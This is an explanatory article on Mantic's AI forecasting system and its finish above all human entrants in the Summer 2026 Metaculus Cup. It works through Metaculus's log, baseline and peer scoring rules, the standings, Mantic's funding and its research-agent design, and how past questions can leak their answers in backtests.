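# Mantic's AI forecasting system in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup

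## The Metaculus Cup and how it scores forecasts

Mantic is a London startup whose forecasting system, built on large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), estimates the probability of world events. In the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and automated systems, Mantic's system was one of two AI systems that finished above every human entrant, which no AI system had done before. In July, during the contest, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win at only 15%, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

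Metaculus, which hosts the cup, is an online platform where anyone with an account can put probabilities on questions about elections, wars, share prices, hurricanes or pop charts. This is called judgmental forecasting, which means predicting events by research and reasoning when there is too little data for a purely statistical model. Metaculus's page for beginners contrasts a vague warning that a recession may come "sometime soon" with a forecast of a 60% chance that the US enters one within twelve months. The second can be compared with what happens, and many such comparisons show how good a forecaster is. Metaculus also combines its users' forecasts on each question into a single figure, called the community prediction.

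### How a Cup runs

Metaculus announced the Cup series in 2025 as the successor to a quarterly contest. The series has three four-month seasons a year, in spring, summer and autumn. About four new questions appear each Friday and open the following Monday, so entrants have a weekend to prepare and to object to unclear wording. Metaculus may add questions midweek in response to breaking news. Many questions close early, while a few stay open for the whole season.

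The Summer 2026 season ended in early September, so it would have started in early May. The previous summer's season ran from 5 May to 1 September. According to Astral Codex Ten, a season has about fifty questions. Four questions a week for seventeen weeks would be 68, so presumably the pace is slower in practice or new questions stop some weeks before the end.

Metaculus set the prize pool at $5,000 and divided it between accurate forecasts and the ten best comments, which can win even if their predictions turn out wrong. Each season also has a side contest between the community prediction and a guest. In summer 2026 the guest was the journalist Dylan Matthews, and Metaculus opened a question on whether the community would beat him. For the autumn season, which began on 28 August, Metaculus promised another $2,500 if the community beats Kiko Llaneras. These sums are small for a company,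 but a startup can use the Cup to build a public record against good human forecasters.

Typical questions come from the week's news. The samples Metaculus gave with its 2025 announcement included who would win the Tour de France and what defence spending target NATO would agree at its summit. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of Mantic's competitors, describes two Cup questions from 2026 in his August post *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He says Preseen's bot worked through the election board's PDF files in Amharic to answer a question about the results of the Ethiopian election, and watched Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. Neither subject has a large dataset, so forecasting it depends on finding the right document and reading it before others do.

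Questions come in several forms, and the questions Metaculus had open across its whole site in June 2026 illustrate them:

- A yes-or-no (binary) question takes one probability. Would the US and India finalise a trade agreement before August? The community gave that 35%.
- Where there is a short list of possible answers, the forecaster spreads 100% over it. On the number of major Atlantic hurricanes before September, the community had about 40% on none and 39% on one.
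- A numeric or date question takes a whole curve of probabilities. For SpaceX's closing share price at the end of August, the community's central estimate was $168.

Each question has written criteria that determine its answer. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus "resolves" the question to Yes or No, to one of the options or to a number, and then scores the forecasts. A question's wording can affect a forecast as much as the research does. When Alexander asked a superforecaster (someone with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments or studies) whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, she put the chance at 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question.

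Bots, which are automated forecasting systems with their own accounts, compete in the Cup alongside people and appear on the same leaderboard. Users may run a bot in addition to their regular account, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which announces another contest on the site. Under Metaculus's general competition rules, entry is free and an algorithm judges most competitions, so bots and people are scored with the same formula.

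Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series for bots only, over much the same months. It forbids human involvement in forecasts, requires a comment explaining the reasoning behind each one, allows one prize-eligible bot per user and reserves the right to inspect the code. FutureEval's rules and results are separate from the Cup's. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten Pro Forecasters, people with strong records whom Metaculus pays to predict, and found the Pros ahead by a statistically negligible 0.26 points per question. The Cup has no selected panel like this and is open to anyone who signs up.

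### From a probability to a score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. All the current scores on the site start from the log score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the natural logarithm of the probability p that the forecaster gave to what then happened:

log score = ln p

A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores ln 0.8, or −0.22. The maximum score is 0, for complete certainty in the right answer, while complete certainty in the wrong one scores minus infinity. To prevent infinite penalties, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on binary questions. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% still gains only 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

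Much of the research on forecasting uses the Brier score instead, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

In this formula, p is the probability of the event itself, and lower scores are better. Most comparisons between AI systems and people use the Brier score, though the Cup does not. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes far less than the log score does. A wrong forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a wrong forecast of 99.9% gets 0.998, which is almost the same, while the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9.

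Log scores are awkward to read because on binary questions they are never above zero. Metaculus therefore publishes two scores derived from them. The baseline score measures a forecast against blind chance. With N possible answers, chance means 1/N on each, and the score is:

baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln(1/N)) / ln N

A uniform guess scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. On a binary question, putting 80% on the right answer scores +68, and putting 80% on the wrong one scores −132. In July, forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning. Keeping that forecast to the end would have scored about −174.

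The peer score is the one that decides the Cup. It is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the other entrants on the same question, times 100:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of the others' ln p)

The subtraction adjusts for some questions being much easier than others. If everybody gives 98% to an event that happens, everybody gets an excellent baseline score and a peer score of about zero. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so one entrant can gain points only if others lose them. A peer score is meaningful only relative to its field, because the same forecast earns more against weak opponents than against strong ones.

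Metaculus scores numeric and date questions the same way, except that it takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, because any exact value on a continuous scale has a probability of zero. A tall, narrow curve around the true value scores well. Metaculus also adds a uniform layer of 0.01 under every curve, so a complete miss receives a large but finite penalty.

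### A worked example

Suppose three people forecast a binary question. Ana says 80%, Ben 60% and Carla 50%. If the event happens, Ana's peer score is

100 × (ln 0.8 − (ln 0.6 + ln 0.5)/2) = 100 × (−0.223 + 0.602) ≈ +38

If it does not happen, what counts is the probability each of them left for No, that is 20%, 40% and 50%:

100 × (ln 0.2 − (ln 0.4 + ln 0.5)/2) = 100 × (−1.609 + 0.805) ≈ −80

The table shows all four scores for the three of them, first if the event happens and then if it does not.

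| Forecast | Log score | Baseline score | Brier score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 80% | −0.22 / −1.61 | +68 / −132 | 0.04 / 0.64 | +37.9 / −80.5 |
| Ben, 60% | −0.51 / −0.92 | +26 / −32 | 0.16 / 0.36 | −5.3 / +23.5 |
| Carla, 50% | −0.69 / −0.69 | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 | −32.6 / +57.0 |

If the event happens, Ben loses points even though he thought it more likely than not, because Ana gave it a higher probability. Carla, who favored neither outcome, gains 57 points if the event does not happen.

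Ana stands to lose about twice what she stands to gain, which looks like a bad bet. It is a good one if she is right about the 80%. Her average result is then 0.8 × 37.9 − 0.2 × 80.5, or about +14. She might be tempted to type in a higher number than she believes and win more, but that does not pay:

| Ana believes 80% and enters | Score if it happens | Score if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +9 | −11 | +5 |
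| 70% | +25 | −40 | +12 |
| 80% | +38 | −80 | +14 |
| 90% | +50 | −150 | +10 |
| 95% | +55 | −219 | 0 |

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating their real beliefs. The log score is proper. If Ana believes the probability is q and enters p, her expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of that expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, where the expression reaches its maximum. The peer score is also proper. It subtracts the other forecasters' average log score, which Ana's forecast cannot affect, and multiplies the result by 100. Neither step changes which p gives her the highest expected score.

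Some plausible rules fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they put on the right answer. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average under that rule, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters have a reason to exaggerate. With log scores, the honest forecast has the best average score, at −0.45, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

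All of this holds only on average. On any single question, the most confident forecaster on the correct side scores best, whether or not that confidence was justified, so Metaculus regards scores on individual questions as not very informative.

### Time and coverage

According to Metaculus's announcement, the Cup's forecasting prize depends on time-averaged scores. Each forecast stands until the entrant replaces it, and counts in proportion to how long it stood. An entrant's score on a question is 0 for the time before their first forecast. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set moment.

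Metaculus gives the example of a five-day question that resolves Yes. The forecaster makes no forecast on day one, enters 40% on day two, raises it to 70% on day three, keeps it there on day four and raises it to 80% on day five. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average to +27. If the forecaster had stayed at 40%, the average would have been about −26, so the positive score depends on the prompt updates.

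Coverage is the share of a question's open period during which the forecaster had a forecast standing. Suppose Ana enters her 80% forecast halfway through the period, and Ben's and Carla's forecasts don't change. Her coverage is 50%, and the half she missed counts as zero, so her +38 becomes +19. Her possible loss also halves, from −80 to −40, and her expected score falls from +14 to +7. Each day of waiting therefore lowers the expected score of a forecaster who is better than the field and raises that of one who is worse.

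Early resolution has a similar effect. If Ana forecasts from the first day of a hundred-day question and the event happens on day 25, her score is +38 for a quarter of the period and 0 for the rest, so she ends up with between 9 and 10 points even though she was right from the start. Metaculus does this to keep the rule proper. To see why, suppose a bill comes to a single vote halfway through the question's period and has an even chance of passing. If it passes, the question resolves Yes immediately. If it fails, the question stays open until its closing date, and everyone can safely lower their forecasts to almost 0%.

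Without the added zeros, a forecast of p before the vote would determine the whole score if the bill passed, but only half of the average if it failed. For a forecaster who thought the bill had an even chance, the expected log score would be ½ ln p + ¼ ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3, or about 67%. Adding zeros for the unused half gives both outcomes the same weight, so the best forecast is 50% again.

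Peer scoring also rewards updating before other forecasters do. Suppose news breaks that makes the event nearly certain, and Ana goes to 98% within the hour while Ben and Carla stay at 60% and 50%. If the event happens, her score for that stretch is +58 instead of +38. Once Ben and Carla also move to 98%, all three score zero from then on, so Ana gains the extra points only until the others react. A bot that reruns its research around the clock is well placed to update first, though this doesn't show how much fast updating contributed to the bots' success in the Cup.

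Entrants can copy the community prediction, which Metaculus describes as a time-weighted median of everyone's forecasts. Metaculus says it does better than most of the people who contribute to it, because individual errors partly cancel and someone is always updating their forecast. To make copying harder, the site hides the community prediction at the start of many tournament questions. It was still hidden on the question about Matthews when 19 people had forecast. Metaculus can also give the hidden period extra weight when it calculates coverage, up to 100% of the total. Entrants can still copy the prediction once it appears.

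### From question scores to a final rank

Metaculus calculates an entrant's total by adding up their peer scores on all the questions in the tournament, a method it introduced in March 2024. A question the entrant didn't forecast adds 0. Each question normally has a weight of 1, but Metaculus typically changes the weight of a question that overlaps heavily with others, because one piece of luck could otherwise count several times.

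On 20 August, about two weeks before the Summer 2026 cup ended, de Neufville recorded the leading entrant, a bot, at 661 points. That averages about 13 points per question over fifty questions, or somewhat more if some had yet to resolve. Ana can expect a similar average if she makes a well-judged forecast of 80% against opponents at 60% and 50% on every question from the day it opens. If she forecasts equally well but on only half the questions, her total halves. If she also joins each of those halfway through its open period, her total falls to a quarter.

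The lowest possible peer score on a binary question is −691, which would have cancelled the leader's whole total. An entrant would get it by forecasting at the 99.9% limit on the wrong side while everyone else was at the limit on the right side. Real fields are never so unanimous, but an entrant who misreads a rule or relies on a stale news story and forecasts 99% can easily lose several hundred points.

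Metaculus divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each entrant's total score, excluding anyone below zero. An entrant with 600 points gets four times as much as one with 300. The purpose is to reward forecasting early and on every question, and squaring does sharply reduce the prize for partial participation. With a quarter of a full participant's total, Ana gets about a sixteenth as much money.

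Squaring the total also slightly weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. If someone with 300 points takes an even gamble on gaining or losing 100, their average total stays the same, but the average of its square rises from 90,000 to 100,000. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, because no single gamble then matters much. Fifty questions may not be enough, especially for an entrant who is a few dozen points behind the leader in late August and cares only about finishing first. It can be sensible for that entrant to make a bolder forecast than the evidence supports.

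## Mantic's entries and where they finished

Toby Shevlane and Ben Day founded Mantic in London in 2024. Shevlane, the chief executive, had spent two and a half years at Google DeepMind, where he co-led a team that tested whether Google's Gemini models had abilities that could be used for harm as well as for legitimate purposes. His Oxford doctorate was about how developers decide whether to release a language model and how people might misuse one. Day, the chief technology officer, has a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and came from a company that used AI to optimize steel production. Most of this comes from Mantic's own website, *The world's most accurate AI predictions*, which listed eight other staff in mid-2026. Two did doctorates in reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by scoring its attempts and making the better ones more likely. Others had worked as an economist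 at Goldman Sachs and a data scientist at the Bank of England.

The company wants to predict world events with superhuman accuracy and sell the predictions to businesses and governments. It built its system to forecast between a week and a year ahead, on subjects where data alone are not enough. Most Cup questions, which stay open for at most four months, fall within that range.

Mantic also wants to sell forecasts in very large numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (November 2026) presents 100,000 of Mantic's forecasts about S&P 500 companies. They cover each company's 2027 revenue and earnings per share under fifty scenarios, both if the scenario happens and if it doesn't (500 × 2 × 50 × 2). Nobody is going to check these forecasts one by one, so a buyer needs another reason to trust them, such as a good record in a public contest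 against people.

### Funding

Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports that Mantic came out of stealth in August 2025 with $4 million in pre-seed funding, the earliest stage of startup investment. Episode 1, a London venture capital firm, led the round. The US trading firm DRW also invested, as did individuals who, Mantic says, include leading researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

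A much larger seed round followed on 18 September 2026, about two weeks after the Summer 2026 Cup ended. It raised $25 million, according to Eclibra's Russian-language article *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) ("Mantic beat 676 superforecasters. What this means for 10-year forecasts"). Eclibra says Radical Ventures led the round, joined by Microsoft's venture fund M12, Thinking Machines Lab, Balderton Capital and earlier investor DRW.

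These details may be unreliable. Eclibra identifies its author as an AI agent, and the title is wrong, because most of the Cup's entrants are not superforecasters. The article does quote Shevlane from an interview with Reuters, which makes the round plausible. Reuters's own report or an announcement from one of the funds would be much better evidence for the amount and the list of investors. The Cup result probably didn't bring in the money, although Eclibra's summary suggests it did. Investors rarely agree a round of this size in two weeks, so they had probably decided based on the earlier seasons.

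Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company that offers Tinker, a service on which customers train models. It also publishes Mantic's technical posts on its website, including the November post and an earlier one about training a model to make predictions from research that other agents had done. The November post lists three reasons for choosing Tinker, including its cost. The publisher of these results is therefore also Mantic's supplier and, if Eclibra's list is right, its part-owner. This doesn't make the results wrong, but Mantic ran the tests itself, and both companies gain if the results look good. The Cup is better evidence in this respect because Metaculus, which has no such stake, sets the questions and calculates the scores.

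The agent in the November post can't be the one that competed in the Summer 2026 Cup either, because Mantic trained it from a model with a knowledge cutoff of 15 September 2026, after the Cup had ended.

### Eighth, then fourth

Mantic's system competes under the account name manticAI. It came 8th of 549 in the Summer 2025 Cup. At the start of that season, forecasters expected the best bot to score about 40% of the top human performers' average, and Mantic scored over 80%. The company launched on 27 August 2025, in the last week of the season.

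Mantic's system came 4th against 539 humans in the Fall 2025 Cup. Mantic says the system finished ahead of six Pro Forecasters and set the highest score an AI had achieved. In the last quarter of 2025, the system also competed in the Market Pulse Challenge, a Metaculus contest on company earnings, share returns and bond yields. Mantic reports that it came 17th of 147, ahead of two Pros, with more than twice the score of the next AI.

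Mantic's fourth place among 539 forecasters is a little less impressive than it sounds, because only 42 of them answered more than three quarters of the questions. A skipped question adds nothing to the total, so most of the others had little chance of finishing near the top. Those 42 included some professionals, though, and fourth was still far better than any off-the-shelf model managed. The best-known comparison, a bot Metaculus ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news search service, came 23rd.

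Some of the forecasts Mantic has published from its 2025 tournaments show where points like these can come from. In a field of several hundred, the other entrants' average is almost the same for any two forecasters, so it cancels out when one peer score is subtracted from the other:

difference in peer score ≈ 100 × ln(p₁/p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the outcome that occurred. The table applies this formula to Mantic and to a hypothetical entrant who copied the community prediction.

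| Question | Mantic | Community | Outcome | Mantic's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new country be invited to join BRICS at its 2025 summit? (June) | 20% | 70% | No | 98 |
| Will Iran's supreme leader appear in public before 14 July 2025? (late June) | 70% | 25% | Yes | 103 |
| Will Revolut's UK banking restrictions end before 26 July 2025? (mid-June) | 5% | 52% | No | 68 |
| Will the US attack Venezuela before 2026? (mid-October) | 54% | 40% | Yes | 30 |

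The percentages are rounded, and the community's figure for Iran is the midpoint of a 20% to 30% range. Mantic earned less than the full advantage because the gap didn't last the whole time the question was open. On BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, the community prediction dropped sharply after a commenter found that Brazil, the host, opposed new invitations. Mantic says its system had already found this and stayed near 20% throughout.

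A forecaster can also gain points by being less wrong than everyone else. When Taiwan voted in July 2025 on whether to recall a group of legislators, the community expected about seven to lose their seats and Mantic expected about four. None did, an outcome Mantic had given a 10% probability.

The company chose these cases for its own website, and in all seven that it describes in detail, its forecast was closer than the community's. The cases are therefore not evidence of how often its forecasts are closer. The tournament totals are a better measure because they include the misses.

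### Spring 2026

The Spring 2026 Cup was larger, with 1,130 human entrants, and Mantic was no longer the best AI in it. People took the first two places and a bot from Preseen took third. Astral Codex Ten lists manticAI and another bot, laertes, among the top ten but doesn't give their exact places in the text, so Mantic must have finished between fourth and tenth.

Rankings in the Cup can change a great deal from one season to the next. Astral Codex Ten found that Preseen's bot had fallen to 40th in the summer contest by early July. Of the people who had made the top ten in spring, only benshindel and MarcosO were there again. Both manticAI and laertes were also in the top ten again.

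In the first months of 2026, manticAI also came fourth of 173 bots in FutureEval, a bots-only series separate from the Cup. Metaculus reported that it scored 4,690 points over 297 questions, and the winner scored 5,442. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together on those 99, manticAI was 19th, below all ten Pros. It averaged about 13 points per question, and the lowest-placed Pro averaged nearly 19.

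A top-ten finish in the Cup is compatible with 19th place in the FutureEval ranking, because the entrants and scoring differ. The FutureEval ranking consists of ten selected professionals and the better bots, while the Cup includes hundreds of people who answer only a few questions. FutureEval scores forecasts at one set time, so it gives no credit for the updating that the Cup rewards. Mantic says its system made a new prediction every day for a Cup question on how much solar capacity China would install in July 2025.

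### Two ways of counting places

Several bots now finish near the top of the Cup, so a bot's place can mean two things. One is its rank among all participants, human and bot. The other is its rank against humans only, which is one more than the number of humans above it.

Prizes may partly explain the second method. Bots can't win the Cup's prizes, as Metaculus (2026) noted when it announced its summer bot tournament, so the humans have to be ranked separately anyway. Ranking a bot against only humans is also the natural way to compare AI with people.

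Mantic was the top AI in both 2025 seasons, so its place was the same whether or not other bots were counted. In spring 2026 Preseen's bot finished above it, so Mantic's place against humans was at least one better than its place in the full list.

The standings on 20 August 2026, which de Neufville reproduced, show how far the two counts can diverge:

| Entrant | Type | Points | Place among all entrants | Place against humans only |
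|---|---|---|---|---|
| laertes | Bot | 660.6 | 1st | 1st |
| benshindel | Human | 620.6 | 2nd | 1st |
| Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 587.6 | 3rd | 2nd |
| cassi | Bot | 556.7 | 4th | 3rd |
| manticAI | Bot | 533.0 | 5th | 3rd |

The last column ranks each entrant only against humans, so cassi and manticAI share third place because each had exactly two people above it, although cassi had 24 more points. Similarly, laertes, a bot, and benshindel, the leading human, are both first because no human was above them. Two bots were above every human, so both can claim first place against the human field, though only one of them has won the Cup.

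### The last two weeks of summer 2026

On 20 August, Mantic was behind two people and two other bots, but by early September it was ahead of every human. In the November post on Thinking Machines Lab's website, Mantic says that it and another AI system outperformed all of the more than 600 human forecasters, and cites a 16 September article in The Economist. Eclibra reports 676 human forecasters and about sixty questions.

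The August figures suggest that Mantic had to gain about 87.5 points on benshindel and 54.6 on Hippopotamus_bartholomeus, or more if either of them also extended their lead over the rest of the field. The formula for the difference between two peer scores converts these gaps into ratios of the two forecasters' probabilities for the actual outcomes. If both forecasters cover every question in full, the differences add up across questions and the ratios multiply. To make up 87.5 points, the product of the ratios has to reach e^0.875, or about 2.4.

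Mantic could have closed the gap with benshindel on a single question by giving 72% to what happened when benshindel gave 30%. It could also have closed the gap over ten questions by giving the right answer a probability about 9% higher each time, for example 70% where benshindel had 64%. Ten is a reasonable guess at how many questions were still to be scored, since the season had over two months' worth of recent questions behind it and the ones that run all season resolve at the end. A rise from fifth place in two weeks is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, and could reflect better forecasts from Mantic, one bad miss by each of the people ahead of it, or some of both.

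The bots' order also changed. Three bots were in the top five on 20 August, but only two finished above all the people. Mantic was one of them, so at least one of laertes and cassi must have finished behind a human.

The available evidence doesn't settle who won. Eclibra writes that Mantic was the winner. According to the picture caption in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a reprint of the Economist article, an AI won the Cup for the first time, but the caption doesn't name the AI. This is consistent with Mantic's account that two bots finished above every human. The evidence also doesn't include the leading entrants' final points, so the exact size of Mantic's rise is unknown.

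Mantic seems more likely to have finished second than first. To win, it would have had to make up 127.6 points on laertes, which requires a product of about 3.6 instead of 2.4. That is possible in two weeks, but laertes was leading and had been in the top ten since at least early July. Mantic would also probably have mentioned an outright win in a post meant to show off its technology, but it wrote only that it was one of two systems ahead of the humans. If Mantic did come second, laertes is the most likely winner, though cassi was also ahead of Mantic in August.

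Eclibra's version could easily have come from the humans-only count. Mantic beat all 676 people whether it came first or second overall, and a writer who read that without knowing about the other bot would naturally assume Mantic had won.

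## Gathering the evidence: research agents and data sources

Mantic's system forecasts in two stages, research and then prediction. Mantic described both in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* in March 2026, before the summer Cup opened in May. In the first stage, research agents collect information relevant to the forecasting question. These agents are language models that can search, read what they find and choose what to look for next. The system condenses their findings into a prompt. In the second stage, a language model reads that prompt and produces a probability.

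Mantic traces this design to academic papers from 2022 and 2024. According to the March post, the most successful approach in tournaments until then had been to combine research designed for forecasting with an off-the-shelf model, a general-purpose language model used as released. Mantic's entries in the 2025 Cups worked this way. Any competitor can rent the same models, so research is one of the few ways a company can get ahead.

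### From a question to a prompt

Mantic's example is a question from autumn 2025, "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?" It names three things the agents will find:

- military buildup in the Caribbean
- statements from President Trump
- the health of the Venezuelan economy

Mantic gives only a partial list and doesn't explain why these items matter, but the reasons are fairly clear. Ships and aircraft in the Caribbean show what the US could do at short notice. The president's statements are evidence of what he intends. A failing economy affects how long Venezuela's government could hold out under pressure, and so whether the US might get what it wanted without an attack.

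A careful forecaster would also want to know how often similar buildups have ended in an attack. De Neufville regards this kind of research as the main advantage of AI forecasters. People often rely on their judgment because looking up the history behind every step would take too long, but a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

The attack happened, so Mantic's 54% was closer than the community prediction. The March post doesn't include the agents' summary, so outsiders can't tell which findings raised the forecast above the community's, or whether the difference came from the second stage.

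In the March design, the prediction model couldn't search for information itself. If the agents missed a fact or the summary left it out, the model could rely only on what it had learned in training, which had ended months earlier. Mantic listed giving the model search tools as a possible next step.

The separation also has advantages. Several models can work from the same summary, so any difference between their forecasts comes from the models rather than lucky searches. Mantic could also run the research once for each of about 10,000 past questions, store the prompts and use them to train a prediction model. But a live contest needs fresh research. An old summary would have added little to Mantic's daily predictions on Chinese solar capacity in the Summer 2025 Cup.

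Mantic's March results show that its research and prediction tools together added at least about 3 points to a model's average baseline score. Mantic tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. With the research and tools, the model averaged 38.6 baseline points before any further training. Without them, it scored less than 38.6 even after training had added 3 points, so it must have started below about 35.6.

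For comparison, a forecaster who answered 18.8% every time would have scored 22.3. That percentage is the share of similar questions that had resolved Yes in the previous tournament. The model beat this baseline by 16 points. The research and tools together therefore account for at least 3 of those points, and perhaps many more. Mantic didn't test the two separately, so the research alone could account for less.

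### Data sources and suppliers

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), published in November, Mantic named news, Wikipedia and economic time series (figures such as inflation or oil output recorded at regular intervals) as kinds of source. These were examples, so the full list is longer. PredictionDesk's *An AI just beat 99% of human traders*, a newsletter issue from about January 2026, credits Mantic with a collection of dozens of sources but doesn't list them. It regards this collection, rather than better prompts, as the company's edge.

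The three named kinds of source fit the Venezuela question well. News reports would cover the buildup and Trump's statements, time series would cover the economy, and Wikipedia would cover earlier US interventions.

Mantic has identified only one data supplier, Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells data services built on Wikipedia and its sister projects. Mantic linked to Wikimedia Enterprise in November when it described its Wikipedia archive. The company has published an article about Mantic as a customer, and the article's summary describes the data as a way to ground Mantic's models in real-world knowledge. The article is undated in the company's news list, but it appears well above a January 2026 announcement, so it is probably more recent. Mantic has not named the suppliers of its news and economic data, though fast and wide news coverage probably matters more in the Cup than an encyclopedia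 does.

Wikimedia Enterprise sells its data in several forms. Its *Snapshot API* delivers a whole edition of Wikipedia, such as the English one, as a single compressed file. Customers get a new file on the first of each month, or as often as daily by arrangement. Other services provide individual articles on request or send changes as they happen. Mantic hasn't disclosed which it uses. Monthly files alone would be a poor source for a contest about current events, because they would be up to four weeks out of date.

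### A dated copy of Wikipedia

Mantic keeps its own copy of Wikipedia's complete revision history, which it said in November came to 1.32 terabytes of indexed and embedded text. Embedding converts passages into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. This lets an agent run a semantic search, which looks for meaning instead of matching words. For example, a search for a naval deployment can find a paragraph about warships that never uses the word "deployment".

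According to Thinking Machines Lab's November post, Wikipedia's public interface can search only the current version of Wikipedia and returns old versions one page per request. Mantic's agent can search Wikipedia as it stood on any past date and read a batch of old pages in one query.

Suppose Mantic wants to test a new version of its system on the Venezuela question, as if the date were 15 October 2025. If the agent used the public interface, it would have to search current articles and then request the October version of each result separately. This would be slow, and the search results would reflect later events. They might include an article about the attack, whose title would reveal the answer even though the article has no October version. If the agent uses the dated copy, it searches only text that was on Wikipedia on 15 October.

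Speed was the other reason for storing the data. Suppliers limit how many requests a customer can make, and during training Mantic runs thousands of forecasting attempts at once. It calculated that the training run it described in November would have taken around nine years within those limits, so it continuously collects data from its suppliers in its own databases, where the agents can reach it quickly.

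The Cup makes much smaller demands. Even researching sixty questions afresh every day for four months would take only about 7,200 runs, which ordinary data services could probably handle. For questions about the future, the current Wikipedia is also the right version to search. The archive therefore probably helped the Cup entry mostly indirectly, by letting Mantic test many versions of its system on past questions and enter a good one.

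### What the Cup entry used

Mantic hasn't published the configuration it entered in the summer, and no other source describes its research stage during the contest. The closest evidence from those months comes from a separate project by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes forecasts that Mantic's system made on 16 June and the reasoning it gave for them.

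| Date | What the source describes | Relation to the Summer 2026 Cup |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Dozens of sources that Mantic can set back to an earlier date | Before |
| March 2026 | Research agents whose findings go into a prompt for a separate prediction model | Before |
| 16 June 2026 | Forecasts with written reasoning | During, but for Bright Line Watch |
| 24 November 2026 | A single agent that does both the research and the prediction; the 1.32 TB Wikipedia archive | After |

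The March design is the best guess for the Cup entry, since Mantic published it less than two months before the season began and had used the same two stages in earlier entries. Mantic may have changed the system before or during the contest. Mantic had some kind of dated archive by January, though not necessarily the Wikipedia copy in its November form. The single agent described in November came too late to be the Cup entry.

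### How past questions leak their answers

Waiting for questions to resolve is a slow way to find out whether a forecasting system has improved, so developers use backtesting, which means running the system on questions whose answers they already know and checking how well it does. The test is fair only if the system is limited to point-in-time data, meaning information that was available on the date of the supposed forecast. Otherwise, it may find the answer in later sources.

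A leak can greatly inflate a forecast's score in a backtest. Mantic's 54% forecast on Venezuela earned a baseline score of +11. If an agent in a backtest found a report of the attack and the system answered 99%, it would score +99. If one question in ten leaked this badly, the average score would rise by almost 9 points. That is more than the 7 points that gpt-oss-120b gained when Mantic trained it with research and tools, so a developer could easily mistake a leak for a real improvement. Leaks during training would do more harm, because they would reward the model for finding answers instead of weighing evidence.

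Filtering by publication date stops the obvious leaks but not all of them. A news site may update a story and leave the original date on it, or show today's headlines next to an article from last year. Search rankings also leak later information, because search engines rank old pages partly by what has become important since.

Language models also carry information from their training. FutureSearch, another company that builds AI forecasters, points out that a model can't forget what it has learned, so developers can test it fairly only on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Cutoffs are typically six to twelve months old, which limits the supply of past questions. The supply can be even smaller for a new model. Mantic's November agent had a cutoff of 15 September, so only ten weeks of events were available for testing when Mantic published its results.

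FutureSearch prevents leaks from the web by capturing 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses for each question at the time of the forecast. This preserves pages from across the web, but only if someone thinks of the question at the time. Today, Mantic can invent a question about last October and search the sources it was storing then. But a page nobody stored, such as a minor ministry's announcement, is missing from the test even if a forecaster could have read it at the time.

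Leaks are common enough to make many published results doubtful. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that several papers claim language models beat superforecasters, but that these papers rely on past questions and many admit to leaks in their research. The review doesn't accept such results as conclusive.

A live contest has no such leak, because nobody has written the later article yet. An event may happen while its question is still open, but every entrant can read about it. For this reason, FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) treats live tournaments as the authoritative test, although the company did most of its development on past questions. The Cup also indirectly tests a developer's archive. If Mantic's archive had leaked badly, the company might have chosen versions that were good at finding leaked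 answers but poor at forecasting, and those versions would probably have done badly in a live contest.

### How research fails

There seems to be no public analysis of research errors in Mantic's system. De Neufville describes weaknesses of AI forecasters in general, and his examples may reflect Preseen's bot more than Mantic's.

Agents can't always read web pages that people can. De Neufville points to JavaScript, a programming language that many sites use to load text or figures after the page has opened. A simple reading tool may receive the page without that content. If a question depends on a figure from an official dashboard, the agent then has to rely on a news story that quotes last week's figure. Its forecast would be vague or outdated on a question where people had simply looked up the number. De Neufville expects this problem to be relatively easy to fix.

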